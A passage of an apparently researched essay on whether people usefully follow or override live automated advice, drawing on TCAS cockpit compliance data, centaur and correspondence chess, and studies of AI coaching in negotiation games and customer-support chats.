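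The failures probably matter for safety, though the evidence is thin. Among close encounters, the four crews who followed a descend command under the strict method averaged 407 feet of vertical separation as they passed the other aircraft. The 12 crews who responded too weakly averaged 295 feet, and the two who flew the opposite way averaged 60 feet.

Radar is also imprecise for this purpose. It updates about every four seconds, so the exact moment of an advisory is uncertain, and the software that smooths the tracks for controllers can distort an aircraft's vertical speed. Flight recorders would provide much better data, but airlines rarely share it. Radar also can't show why a crew failed to respond.

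### What pilots say about refusing

EUROCONTROL and IATA surveyed pilots online and received 3,800 responses. Of the respondents, 1,387 had experienced a resolution advisory in the previous five years. About 15 percent of those who went on to the next question had been involved in at least one advisory that the crew did not follow, or did not follow precisely. EUROCONTROL estimates from the answers that crews fail to follow about 11 percent of advisories.

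This is far below the 45 percent or more that the radar data suggest. Some pilots may have been reluctant to admit breaking a rule, but a simpler explanation is that many thought they had obeyed. A pilot who hears "Climb", pulls up gently and sees the other aircraft pass will remember following the command, even though the radar data show that the response was too weak. Coached negotiators who are asked how often they follow the software could overstate their compliance for the same reason.

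Of the 131 pilots who gave a reason for not following the advisory, 45 percent said they had seen the other aircraft and decided to rely on their eyes. Another 15 percent said the advisory ended before they could act, and 11 percent were too close to the ground. Only 5 percent said they didn't trust the system, and 4 percent had a conflicting instruction from a controller. EUROCONTROL thinks 38 percent of the refusals might have been legitimate. Almost three-quarters of the rest involved a pilot who relied on sight.

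This can go badly wrong, even though it resembles the independent judgement that a human in the loop is supposed to contribute. In one incident, the pilot of a regional jet on approach saw an ultralight aircraft and judged that it was already above the jet. When TCAS commanded a climb, the pilot descended instead to pass underneath. The ultralight was actually 200 feet below. The two aircraft passed 200 feet apart vertically and 0.07 nautical miles (about 130 metres) apart horizontally.

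A correct command can also look obviously wrong. The crew of a Boeing 777 heard "Descend, crossing descend" while their display showed another aircraft climbing towards them from below. The captain thought descending would bring the two aircraft closer, and the crew ignored the command. But the other aircraft was climbing so fast that the system had calculated a safe path beneath it. The aircraft passed 100 to 200 feet apart vertically. A negotiator who plans to reject only cues that look clearly wrong, such as one to offer more than the asking price, has to be sure that they are wrong.

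Reliance on sight can't explain all the failures. It fits the survey's finding that 46 percent of the advisories crews did not follow came below 3,000 feet, compared with 14 percent of those they followed. But Michalski and Drozdowski found poor compliance with climb commands above 29,000 feet too, where crews are less likely to spot the other aircraft. The survey probably covers deliberate refusals, while the radar data also include pilots who were startled, slow or too gentle with the controls. Only pilots who refused deliberately were using their power to refuse, and as the regional jet shows, even a deliberate refusal may make things worse.

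### Changing the words

Pilots responded wrongly in some cases because of the wording. The previous version of TCAS had the command "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which meant that the pilot should climb or descend more slowly. The display showed whether to reduce the speed to 2,000, 1,000, 500 or zero feet per minute, but the words gave neither the direction of the change nor its size. EUROCONTROL reports many cases in which pilots increased their vertical speed instead, and this command made up to two-thirds of all resolution advisories.

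The current version replaced it with "Level off, level off". The target vertical speed is always zero, and the phrase describes something pilots do on every flight. In the later radar data, crews followed level-off commands better than any other common type. On the lenient method, 62 to 69 percent were following at eight seconds, and almost none moved the wrong way. The two versions were never directly compared on this measure, so the gain from the new wording is uncertain. In the survey, the type of advisory made no difference to whether pilots said they had followed it.

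The coaching cue "Offer 120" is as clear as the cockpit cue "Level off", while "push back on price" is as vague as "adjust". Clear wording makes a person more likely to carry out a cue correctly, but it doesn't help them notice when the cue is wrong.

### Handing the manoeuvre to the autopilot

Airbus concluded that better wording and training would not be enough. In HindSight (2008), EUROCONTROL's safety magazine, the Airbus engineer Paule Botargues attributes reactions that were late, excessive or opposite to the command to surprise and stress. The procedure added to the stress because it required a technique pilots seldom use. On hearing a command, the pilot had to switch off the autopilot and the flight director (a pair of bars on the main display that show where to point the aircraft), then adjust the nose by hand until the vertical speed reached the green band.

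Airbus therefore connected TCAS to the autopilot. If the autopilot is on, it flies the manoeuvre, aiming for a speed just inside the green band. If it is off, the flight director bars show the pilot what to do. The crew can revert to the manual procedure at any time. An analysis of more than 130,000 A350 and A380 flights found that crews left the autopilot on in 91 percent of advisories, according to *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, an article in Airbus's own magazine, Safety First. SESAR, a European research programme, has proposed a similar connection more generally because pilots often do not respond as TCAS expects, which reduces its safety benefits, according to its *Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*.

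EUROCONTROL's experts scored possible remedies against 22 ways a crew might fail to follow an advisory. They rated automation as very effective and training as having little effect across most of the 22. These ratings are expert judgement, and Airbus's 91 percent measures how often crews accept the function, not how well it prevents collisions. Michalski and Drozdowski found no clear difference in compliance between Airbus and Boeing aircraft, but many of the Airbus aircraft may not have had the function active.

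When the autopilot flies the manoeuvre, the pilot supervises instead of carrying out the instructions, watching whether the vertical speed reaches the green band and taking over if it doesn't. This improves oversight of the manoeuvre but doesn't help the pilot judge whether climbing was the right decision. In a negotiation, the equivalent would be a voice agent that makes the offer while the manager listens, ready to interrupt.

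### When the cue is wrong

The radar study treats every TCAS command as correct, so it can't show whether pilots would reject a wrong one. Researchers have used simulators to test what happens when an aid gives wrong advice.

Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder (2001) studied how pilots respond to ice on an aircraft's wings and tail. Pilots have to know where the ice is, because a wing stall and a tail stall call for nearly opposite responses. Pushing the nose down is right for a wing stall but can be disastrous in a tail stall. Twenty-seven pilots were split into three groups of nine, and each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. One group had no decision aid, the second had a status display that showed the icing condition, and the third had a command display that showed what to do. The researchers varied whether the aid was accurate, how familiar the kind of icing was, when it began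 and whether the autopilot was on.

Pilots with either display handled the ice better than pilots without an aid when the information was accurate, but worse when it was inaccurate. Inaccurate information did the most harm with the command display and when the icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in dangerous settings unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

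A likely reason is that a person has to interpret a status cue before acting on it. A pilot who reads that there is ice on the tail has to connect this with how the aircraft is handling, and may notice that the two don't fit. A pilot can follow a command without making this comparison. On the supplier call, a manager who had just heard 114 would see exactly what had gone wrong from "they're asking 140", but not from "Offer 120". But wrong status cues also left pilots worse off than no aid, and the experiment had only nine pilots in each group.

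A buyer therefore also needs to know how often a coach is wrong and how much harm its errors do. If, compared with no cue, a correct cue brings a benefit *g* and a wrong one does harm *c*, then cues help on average only if the share that is correct exceeds *c*/(*g* + *c*). If a wrong cue does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the coach has to be right more than 75 percent of the time. Command cues increase the harm from a wrong cue and therefore raise the threshold. A coach that is right 99 percent of the time may be well above its threshold, but the manager could still be unable to stop the one cue in a hundred that is wrong.

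People can respond to a statement of fact as if it were a command. In a simulator study published in 1998, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots a false message that an engine was on fire, while the other engine instruments looked normal. Every pilot who received the message shut down the engine. Yet the pilots said that such a message would not be enough on its own and that they would look for other signs of fire. The message only reported a fire, but it was so strongly associated with shutting down the engine that it worked as a command.

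About two-thirds of these pilots later remembered at least one other sign of fire, although the simulator had shown none. This is a problem for the test of answerability, because the pilots could give a reason for what they did, and probably believed it, but it was false. An employer would have to compare a coached manager's account with a recording of the call to find out whether the manager really had a reason for saying "120".

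The crash of Air France flight 447 shows how a command cue can mislead a pilot in an emergency. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed on an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. All 228 people aboard died. The flight director's command bars disappeared when the speed readings failed, then came back several times, sometimes directing the pilot to raise the nose. The procedure for unreliable airspeed told crews to switch the flight director off, but this crew left it on.

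In its final report in 2012, the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, listed the bars among the factors that could explain why the crew failed to recognise the stall. It said the bars may have led the crew to believe that their actions were appropriate. The BEA did not establish that the pilot was following the bars, so the case is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. But it illustrates how a cue that returns after a fault can lead people to think the system is working again. A year before the crash, Botargues had presented the automatic return of the same kind of bars during a TCAS command as an advantage in HindSight, because they give the pilot an unambiguous order, but this helps only when the order is right.

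### How far this applies to conversation

Two findings from cockpits carry over reasonably well to calls. First, people ordered to obey a cue often fail to do so, even when their lives depend on it. An employer who tells staff to follow every prompt can't assume that they will, or that those who don't are exercising judgement, since many of the pilots were late or mistaken. Second, a wrong command cue tends to do more damage than a wrong status cue. This probably depends on how people process advice under time pressure, which is much the same on a call as in a cockpit, though nobody has shown that the effect is equally large on calls.

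The case for obeying TCAS applies poorly to live AI coaching. TCAS is a certified system that performs one narrow task with a few commands, and engineers monitored its faults for years before they revised it. A general-purpose language model that coaches a negotiation may have to deal with price, delivery terms and the supplier's mood, and it can make errors about each that no one has catalogued. The company that buys it will rarely have data on the results comparable to a year of radar data.

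Pilots also train to respond to TCAS advisories. In the survey, between 84 and 90 percent said they were tested on TCAS at least once a year. But the commands that seem most wrong, such as those to cross another aircraft's path, featured in only about a third of pilots' training. Pilots who had followed their advisory were somewhat more likely to have had unannounced simulator exercises. A salesperson, by contrast, may get an hour's introduction to a coaching product, with no practice in rejecting a bad cue.

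The negotiator does have one advantage, since a pilot on a collision course cannot ask for a minute to think.

The most important difference is that both crews want to avoid a collision, while a buyer and a supplier want different prices. Each crew is safer if the other does exactly what its TCAS unit commands, so a pilot who refuses a command must not maneuver in the opposite direction. The supplier isn't relying on the manager to say "120", and just hears a different offer if the manager ignores the cue.

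## Whether the person improves on the machine: evidence from computer-assisted chess

Regulators don't ask pilots to improve on a TCAS command, so the cockpit studies mostly measure how closely pilots follow it. Chess is a better test of whether a person improves on a machine. In centaur chess, also called advanced or freestyle chess, players may consult chess programs (engines) but choose every move themselves. Engines can also play without a person, which provides a baseline for judging the teams.

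### From León to the freestyle tournaments

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played the first such match, over six games, against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998. Kasparov used the program Fritz 5 and Topalov used ChessBase 7.0, according to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*, and both could look up past games in a large database. Hartston (1998) reported in *Chess* that Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in a quickplay match that spring. With computers, they each won two games and drew two, according to The Independent. The engines may have cancelled out Kasparov's edge in calculation, though six games are weak evidence. Kasparov then won a five-minute playoff in which, as The Independent noted, neither player had time to use a laptop.

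Between 2005 and 2008 the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight online freestyle tournaments, which the German magazine Computer-Schach und Spiele (CSS) organised. People, teams with engines and engines on their own could enter. Each side had 60 to 90 minutes plus 15 to 30 seconds per move, or roughly two to three minutes a move in a 40-move game.

Two amateurs from New England, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first Freestyle tournament. They were rated 1685 and 1398, ordinary for club players, while grandmasters are usually rated above 2500. Using three computers, they beat teams of strong grandmasters (ChessBase, *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*, 2005). Hydra, a chess machine with special hardware and up to 32 processors, did not reach the quarter-finals (ChessBase, *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament*, 2005). The amateurs' win may not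 have been pure luck, since Cramton also qualified for the final of the eighth tournament, according to ChessBase.

Engines playing alone were never far behind teams of people and engines. At the third event, in 2006, three copies of the engine Rybka reached the tie-breaks without human help. None advanced, but neither did a grandmaster with an engine or a previous champion using Hydra, according to Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who took part. In June 2007, a 32-processor machine called Mission Control, playing on its own, came first among 112 participants in the qualifying stage of the sixth event (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007), then finished sixth in the final. The winner was Vasik Rajlich, who played with his wife Iweta, an international master (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). Rajlich had also written Rybka,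 so a better engine, as well as better people, might have contributed to the win.

### What the people did

The people in these teams rarely calculated better than their engines, but they could choose the opening and steer the game towards positions that suited them or that the opponent had handled badly before. They could also run several engines and decide between them when they disagreed, although a program could do some of this by taking a vote.

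They also directed the analysis. An engine can't examine every possible continuation deeply because there are far too many. A player who suspects that a neglected move is good can enter it on the board, let the engine search from there, then step back and compare. In a 2010 essay for the New York Review of Books, Kasparov credited the 2005 winners with skill at this, which he thought had outweighed the grandmasters' better understanding of chess.

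In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship in correspondence chess, gives examples from this slower form of the game. In one, both players followed a published opening line for 20 moves. The book gave White only one continuation, which engines of the time favoured because it left White a pawn ahead, even though Black could set up a blockade and draw. Edwards found a rook move that led to a winning ending too far ahead for those engines to calculate. He calls another opening discovery, from a 2017 game, "human inspired and computer confirmed". The Indian grandmaster Viswanathan Anand reached the same position a month later and played something else.

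Live coaching reverses this order of work. Edwards proposed a move and the machine checked it over days, while the purchasing manager with an earpiece gets the machine's proposal first and has about a second to check it.

### Regan's comparison of teams and engines

Tournament results depend partly on luck and pairings, so Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, compared the quality of the moves. For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), he collected 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments and 849 by engines alone in the same years. A performance was usually one entrant's games in one event, with at least 100 moves. Half of the engine performances came from international computer competitions and half from CEGT, a project that runs long matches between engines. Regan split those matches into ten-game segments to make them comparable.

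The engine Stockfish 4, released in August 2013, then analysed every position. Regan used its output to calculate three measures:

- Move matching is the percentage of moves that were the same as Stockfish's first choice.
- Raw error is the average amount by which a move worsened the player's position, as Stockfish evaluated it.
- Scaled error is the same average with less weight on errors in positions where one side is already ahead. People make much larger raw errors in such positions, and engines do so only slightly less.

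Both error measures leave out positions in which one side leads by more than the equivalent of three pawns.

If the two groups had been equally good, each would have filled about half of the top places. On move matching, freestyle teams took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. They kept this lead when Regan added engines from the following five years. But on both error measures, the teams took slightly less than half of the top places.

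A team can match Stockfish's moves more often than an engine does and still have a larger average error. If the team matches Stockfish on 60 moves out of 100 and loses 0.20 pawns on each of the other 40, its average error is 0.08 pawns per move. An engine that matches on 55 moves and loses 0.10 pawns on each of the other 45 has an average error of 0.045. The match rate counts a harmless second-best move and a blunder equally, while the error measures reflect how much each move loses.

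Regan attributes the split to the CEGT matches, whose engines did much better on the error measures than those in the other computer events. One likely reason is that CEGT engines had two hours for their first 40 moves, more than the freestyle teams had. Lopsided positions could also have hurt the teams' scores, because a player who is winning may choose a safe, simple move that Stockfish counts as an error. The scaled measure is meant to allow for this, but the teams did not score best on it either. People may also have sometimes overruled their engines and made bad mistakes, but these averages can't separate that from the other causes.

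In a 2010 version of the study, Regan used Rybka 3 to judge the moves, which could have favored the many teams that had played with older versions of Rybka. The later version used Stockfish 4, which did not exist during the tournaments, so the teams' agreement with it suggests that they often found moves that engines of the time missed. The study still doesn't isolate what the people contributed. Teams could pick the best engine available and run several at once, and Regan never compared a team with its own engine playing alone on the same hardware.

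A coached negotiator could agree with a good adviser on almost every sentence and still make one ruinous offer. Measuring the harm done by disagreements is therefore a better way to judge a coached person than measuring how often they agree with the adviser.

### Correspondence chess since then

The freestyle series ended in 2008, and engines have become much stronger since. The best later evidence comes from correspondence chess, in which players send each other moves over days or weeks. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines. In a recent world championship final, each player had 50 days for every ten moves, according to ICCF's *WC29/final, World Championship 29 Final*.

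The share of draws has risen for decades. In the table below, the counts up to the 32nd final come from the Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA), and those for the 33rd come from the federation's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025).

| Final | Years | Games counted | Draws | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1965–1968 | 132 | 49 | 37% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 120 | 52 | 43% |
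| 16th | 1999–2004 | 136 | 74 | 54% |
| 22nd | 2007–2010 | 136 | 80 | 59% |
| 26th | 2010–2015 | 136 | 112 | 82% |
| 29th | 2015–2018 | 136 | 123 | 90% |
| 31st | 2019–2022 | 136 | 121 | 89% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 136 | 119 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 136 | 126 | 93% |

Even these figures overstate how often players win by playing better. In the 32nd final, one player lost 13 of 16 games, which leaves at most four wins in the 120 games between the others. Edwards won that title with two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. In the 33rd final, all ten wins resulted from the sudden death of Aleksandr Dronov, a former champion. Ten players who had drawn every other game shared the title. According to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026), players in the 34th final had finished 54 percent of their games by 23 August 2026, all of them draws.

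### Two readings of the draws

One reading is that the person no longer adds anything and the games are effectively between engines. Results among players of very different strength support this. In a preliminary group that finished by March 2025, the ICCF table lists six players rated between 1938 and 2410 who drew every game among themselves. Under the standard rating formula, the 472-point gap between the highest and lowest rated should give the stronger player a score of about 94 percent. In an earlier group, a player rated 2059 finished first, ahead of one rated 2411 (ICCF, *DE15A pr 33, DE 15th Webserver Anniversary pr 33*). These are two small groups, but a person's skill seems unlikely to matter much if such large differences in it have so little effect.

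Permission to use an engine did not guarantee good results, though. A seventh player in the 2025 group, rated 1525, lost all six games. That player may not have used an engine, or may have stopped playing.

The other reading is that people still add something, but drawn games don't show it. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly, and a player can usually make small errors without losing. Suppose a player loses only after giving away a total of one pawn's worth of advantage. An engine that gives away half a pawn per game and a team of person and engine that gives away a third would both draw every time, although the team plays better.

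In a game against Sergey Osipov in the 32nd final, Edwards saw that White would win if Black's b-pawn could be lured far enough forward, and manoeuvred for dozens of moves to get it to advance one square. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is a draw under the rules. Edwards tried another plan, and the game was drawn. If the analysis was right, a human plan made progress that the result doesn't show. But this is Edwards's own account, and Edwards doesn't say whether a modern engine with more time would have found the same plan.

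Edwards is fairly pessimistic overall. Edwards says that hard-working players could still win through research until neural-network engines arrived, and that slow manoeuvring in blocked positions may be the main hope left. I would be reading these games too generously if I treated that hope as an established advantage.

Draws also can't show whether the people improve on their engines, because the games compare the finalists only with one another. If all 17 finalists improved on their engines by the same amount, they would still draw. Measuring what the people add would require an engine to enter alone, on equal hardware and with equal time.

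Correspondence players are trying new formats to make differences in strength visible again. Bokar (2025), in *Exciting New ICCF & TCEC Collaboration*, announced an unrated trial in which games start from unbalanced positions, an idea taken from the engine championship TCEC. Another experiment, a tournament of 78 games that began in November 2025, gives more credit for a draw to the side with extra material. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, says that about 98 percent of games in many tournaments now end in draws, too many for the usual tie-breaks to work. Either format could separate strong teams from weak ones, but neither includes a lone engine as a control. According to ICCF's *Report of the Rules Director*, the federation's rules committee also discussed a division without engines, but the idea did not get majority support.

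The freestyle results make it likely that some people improved on the engines of 2005 to 2008. With current engines, the evidence is consistent with people adding either nothing or too little to change results.

### Why a team can be worse than its engine

Because the person in a centaur team can always copy the engine's move, the team would do no worse than its engine if the person used it in the best possible way. People may not use engines that way, so centaur teams can be worse than their engines, despite the common defence that they can't.

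Suppose an engine chooses a good move in 95 positions out of 100 and a bad one in the other five. The person can play the engine's move or a different one. For simplicity, assume that any replacement for a bad move is good and any replacement for a good move is bad.

| What the person does | Bad moves corrected | Good moves spoiled | Good moves in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies | 0 | 0 | 95 |
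| Departs 3 times | 2 | 1 | 96 |
| Departs 10 times | 2 | 8 | 89 |

The person who departs from the engine's choice ten times has made the team worse than the engine alone, even though they could have copied every move. Being able to depart helps only if the person knows when to do it. In this example, more than half of the departures have to be right. As with cues, the threshold is higher if a wrong departure does more harm than a right one does good.

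Overriding the engine equally often does more harm when the engine is better. If the engine is right 99 times out of 100, a person who overrides it ten times can correct at most one bad move and must spoil at least nine good ones, leaving at most 91 good moves. This happens even if the person is as skilled as before, because there are fewer mistakes to correct.

People can also make mistakes when copying an engine's move. During the 33rd final, Uri Blass wrote in the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (started by Uski, 2023) that the only win might come from such a blunder. Blass also pointed out that players can draw with moves the engine wouldn't suggest but doesn't rate as mistakes. Many departures from the engine's suggestions are therefore harmless, and a high override rate (the share of cues a person rejects or changes) need not mean that the person is making the result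 better or worse.

The person who departed from the engine's advice ten times caught two of its five bad moves, while the person who always copied it caught none but had better results overall. If one of those five moves had instead been a business decision that could bankrupt a company, the owners might prefer the first person despite the lower total.

### What chess leaves out

In chess, a bad move harms only the player who makes it. The engine also searches for moves that win or at least don't lose, which is what the player wants, so the player never has a reason to refuse a move that would improve the result. A salesperson may have to refuse a cue that would close the sale by misleading the customer, and chess results don't show whether a person would do that.

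Chess players can also check advice far more easily than people acting on live coaching. An engine normally displays a numerical evaluation and the line of play it expects, which the player can step through on a board. Freestyle players had minutes to do this, and correspondence players have days.

In one respect, chess probably understates what a person can contribute. The engine has the entire position, so the player can't notice a piece it missed, whereas the purchasing manager heard the supplier ask for 114 when the software registered 140. Edwards did use some outside knowledge when he chose one opening partly because Osipov had played it inaccurately before, but a negotiator may know far more about a counterpart than a chess player needs to. The declining human contribution in chess is therefore weak evidence that negotiators have nothing to add.

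The tournament tables also don't show which players only passed on the engine's moves. One finalist might copy the engine for 16 games while another spends weeks testing each of its suggestions, and both could finish with 16 draws. The difference would show only if the engine suggested a bad move.

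## What people do with live advice in negotiations and customer calls

People refuse a lot of the live advice they get in negotiation experiments and customer-service chats. Refusals are easier to measure in these settings than from chess tournament tables, because the software can record each suggestion and what the person did with it. It is harder to tell whether people refuse the bad advice in particular, because none of the negotiation or customer-service studies planted wrong suggestions to see who would catch them.

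### One AI in three roles

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play an online trading game in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, but players had their own private values for the other colours, so two players could both gain from a swap. On each turn, one player proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the software picked one of them at random. A game lasted nine turns, and players earned a bonus based on their gains.

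Each group played three games in random order, with a different kind of AI help in each. On every turn, each player could use the AI or act alone, and the other players couldn't see which they chose.

- The Advisor recommended an offer or a response and gave a reason. The player could send the recommendation, change it or ignore it.
- The Coach commented on a move that the player had already drafted, and the player could then revise it.
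- The Delegate made the move itself. The player could read its reason but could not change or stop the move.

The Advisor is the closest to an earpiece that says "Offer 120". The Coach requires players to form their own judgement before they see the AI's, which is one of the remedies for anchoring that Sterz and colleagues cite. A player who chooses the Delegate decides in advance to obey the AI for one turn.

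Players had 60 seconds to make an offer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model behind all three modes, took 10.55 seconds on average to respond, which left someone using the Advisor about 49 seconds to read the suggestion, judge it and send an offer. A negotiator with an earpiece has to do this within a pause of about two seconds.

The AI played somewhat better than people did. When copies of it played one another, they achieved 59.5 percent of the largest total gain that the chips allowed. Groups of people without AI had achieved 53.7 percent in an earlier study of the same game, which Zhu and colleagues used as their baseline. The main results were as follows:

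| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers made with the AI | 54.9% | 43.4% | 48.5% |
| Responses to offers made with the AI | 28.5% | 27.3% | 26.4% |
| Players who would choose this mode again | 44.0% | 15.2% | 19.3% |
| Group gain compared with the baseline, in percentage points | +0.6 | +2.6 | +8.4 |
| Accepted trades | 324 | 372 | 352 |
| Joint gain per accepted trade, AI-assisted offers | $3.20 | $2.90 | $3.29 |
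| Joint gain per accepted trade, manual offers | $2.68 | $2.75 | $3.11 |

Players made about half of their offers without the AI. Between 28 and 38 percent of players, depending on the mode, never used it to make an offer. Players used it even less to decide whether to accept someone else's offer, and this use declined as the game went on. Those who had said beforehand that they trusted AI used it more.

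Players who asked the Advisor for an offer mostly sent what it recommended, and 29 percent changed it. The changes made the trade smaller in 49 percent of cases and larger in 37 percent. The Coach had less influence. After its comments, 30.5 percent of players changed their offer. When deciding whether to accept a trade, players kept their original decision 96 percent of the time, even when the Coach recommended the opposite. Drafting a move first may protect people's independent judgement so strongly that they ignore good advice.

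### The Delegate's uncertain advantage

Players liked the Advisor best, and one explained, "I still have full control." But group gains rose most with the Delegate, by 8.4 percentage points over the baseline. The p-value was 0.033, so a difference at least this large would arise about three times in a hundred if the Delegate had no effect. Zhu and colleagues compared three modes with the baseline, which made it more likely that at least one would differ by chance. When they corrected for this, the p-value rose to 0.10, above the usual limit of 0.05. The gain for individual players was not significant even before the correction.

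The baseline is also weak because its 72 groups played in the earlier study. The recruitment, pay and game were the same, but the players may have differed in ways nobody measured. So the Delegate may have helped groups, but the experiment doesn't establish that it did.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the Delegate's apparent advantage to a "human filter". They argue that people using the Advisor or the Coach ignored good suggestions or made them more cautious, whereas the Delegate's offers reached the other players unchanged. If this were right, keeping a person in control of each offer would measurably worsen results.

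Their own figures on accepted trades don't fit this explanation well. Accepted AI-assisted offers brought an average joint gain of $3.20 in Advisor games (158 trades) and $3.29 in Delegate games (160 trades). The Advisor figure includes offers that players had edited, so editing can't have made the accepted offers much worse. Players also used the AI for more of their offers with the Advisor than with the Delegate, so they weren't ignoring it more.

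The larger difference was in the offers people made without AI. Multiplying the number of accepted trades by the average gain gives a total of about $926 for Advisor games and $1,105 for Delegate games. Of the $179 difference, AI-assisted offers account for only $21. The other $158, or 88 percent, came from manual offers, which were more numerous and more valuable in Delegate games.

Zhu and colleagues recognise that the manual offers accounted for the difference. They suggest that the Delegate's strong offers encouraged everyone to trade more boldly, while the filtered offers in Advisor games did not. But the accepted AI-assisted offers in Advisor games were nearly as good and nearly as numerous as the Delegate's, so they should have encouraged players about as much. The researchers concede this when they discuss players who never used the AI. They also suggest that skilled bargainers may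 have chosen to play by hand in Delegate games because the only alternative was to give up control. In Advisor games, the same people might have asked for a suggestion, leaving weaker players to make the manual offers.

The AI-only games also fit poorly with the idea that human filtering does harm. Groups with access to the Delegate achieved about 62 percent of the possible gain, although people still made half of the offers. Groups made up only of AIs achieved 59.5 percent. The difference could be due to chance, but if human filtering were harmful, the AI-only groups should have done better.

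The Advisor may also have left groups with less by making each player choosier. Players who used it accepted 40 percent of the offers they received, compared with 50 percent for those who didn't, and Advisor games ended with the fewest trades.

The study did not record which of the AI's suggestions were mistakes, so it does not show that the players' changes were wise. Some changes may have served a purpose the score doesn't measure. People in this game tend to favour even swaps, such as one chip for one chip, and Zhu and colleagues point out that such offers can build trust over a long relationship. Trust was of little use to anonymous players who met for nine turns, but a purchasing manager who needs the same supplier next year might reasonably reject a suggestion to press for another 2 percent.

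### Advice in Diplomacy

An earlier experiment compared advice on actions with advice on what to say. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private, write their moves in secret and reveal them together. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) built an adviser from Cicero, an AI that plays the game and exchanges messages in ordinary English. Forty-one people played in 12 games, and Cicero also competed in each one. On each ten-minute turn, the software randomly gave each player suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither, and updated the advice whenever the player sent a message.

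Novices, who had never played before, accepted 32.6 percent of the suggested moves but only 6.3 percent of the suggested messages. Experienced players accepted 6.4 percent of the moves and 3.4 percent of the messages.

The figures for messages probably understate the influence of the advice. Gu and colleagues found many cases in which a player reworded the suggested message without changing its meaning. In one, the adviser suggested "bounce in Galicia again?" and the player wrote "Do you want to bounce in Galicia again?" Similarly, a manager on the supplier call who hears "Offer 120" and says "We could do 120" has followed the cue, but a search for identical wording would find no match.

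The rate at which people accept advice can also overstate how much it influences them. At the start of a turn, 80 percent of the novices' planned moves already matched the advice, and that share was about a tenth lower by the end. Gu and colleagues take the decline as a sign that novices did not follow the advice blindly, but it could equally mean that the advice changed as the conversation went on. The high starting share suggests that many novices who followed a suggestion would have made that move anyway, unless they had read the advice before planning.

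With advice, novices did about as well as experienced players, according to a statistical model of points gained per turn based on only 41 players. The game records are consistent with this. In five games where novices received both kinds of advice, only one player was eliminated early, when three or four is typical. The software assigned advice at random, so the comparison between turns with and without it is fairly reliable. The comparison between novices and experienced players is weaker because the two groups came from different places and differed in more than experience.

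Players gained most when they had suggested moves and messages together. Suggested messages alone were associated with slightly worse results. Cicero's weaknesses may explain this. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Cicero won nearly every game against people, including top players, but was less persuasive than they were, and they could reliably tell that it was an AI. When copies of Cicero played one another, starting as France rather than Russia added 2.8 points to a player's result, while the best form of communication added only about 0.2, which was indistinguishable from zero.

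Players who rejected Cicero's messages therefore probably lost little. Veterans who rejected its moves may have lost more, but it's hard to be sure. Cicero sometimes suggested attacking a country the player wanted as an ally, and a move that was strong for Cicero could be poor for a player with a different plan.

One player's refusal to follow advice shows what a person can contribute. The player had captured Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it on the next turn. When Russia asked about the attack, the adviser suggested feigning ignorance. The player instead asked Turkey for military support and kept Warsaw. The player had an alternative ready and ten minutes to arrange it, which few people have during a phone call.

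### Suggested replies in customer support

Call centres provide much more data, from people doing their ordinary jobs. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support workers at a large business software company. The workers answered technical questions from small businesses in text chats that typically lasted about 40 minutes. A system built on GPT-3, an early large language model, showed some of them suggested replies and links to technical documents. They could use, change or ignore each suggestion.

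The company gave workers access at different times, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. The researchers could therefore compare how each worker's results changed after gaining access with how results changed over the same months among colleagues without it. The main study was not randomised, because managers chose who went first. A small randomised pilot produced similar results.

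Access to live AI advice raised the number of problems that workers solved per hour by 15 percent on average. Less skilled and less experienced workers improved by 30 percent. The most skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their chats fell slightly. The system had learned partly from top performers' chats, so its advice to the best workers largely repeated methods they already used.

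On average, workers followed 38 percent of the suggestions. The company counted a suggestion as followed if the worker copied it or typed something very similar, which avoids the problem with the Diplomacy messages. The fifth of workers who followed the fewest suggestions in their first month became about 10 percent more productive, and the fifth who followed the most gained nearly 25 percent. Following the advice may have caused some of this difference, but people may also have followed it more where it suited their work.

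Workers who were reluctant at first followed more suggestions over the following months. Those with more than a year's experience started out following 30 percent of suggestions, compared with 37 percent for newcomers, but had caught up after five months. The most skilled workers increased their use as quickly as everyone else, even though the suggestions slightly lowered the quality of their chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that they may have accepted an adequate reply because writing a better one took more effort. A manager who watched only the acceptance rate would have thought these workers were finding the tool more useful, and would have missed the drop in quality.

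### When the suggestions stopped

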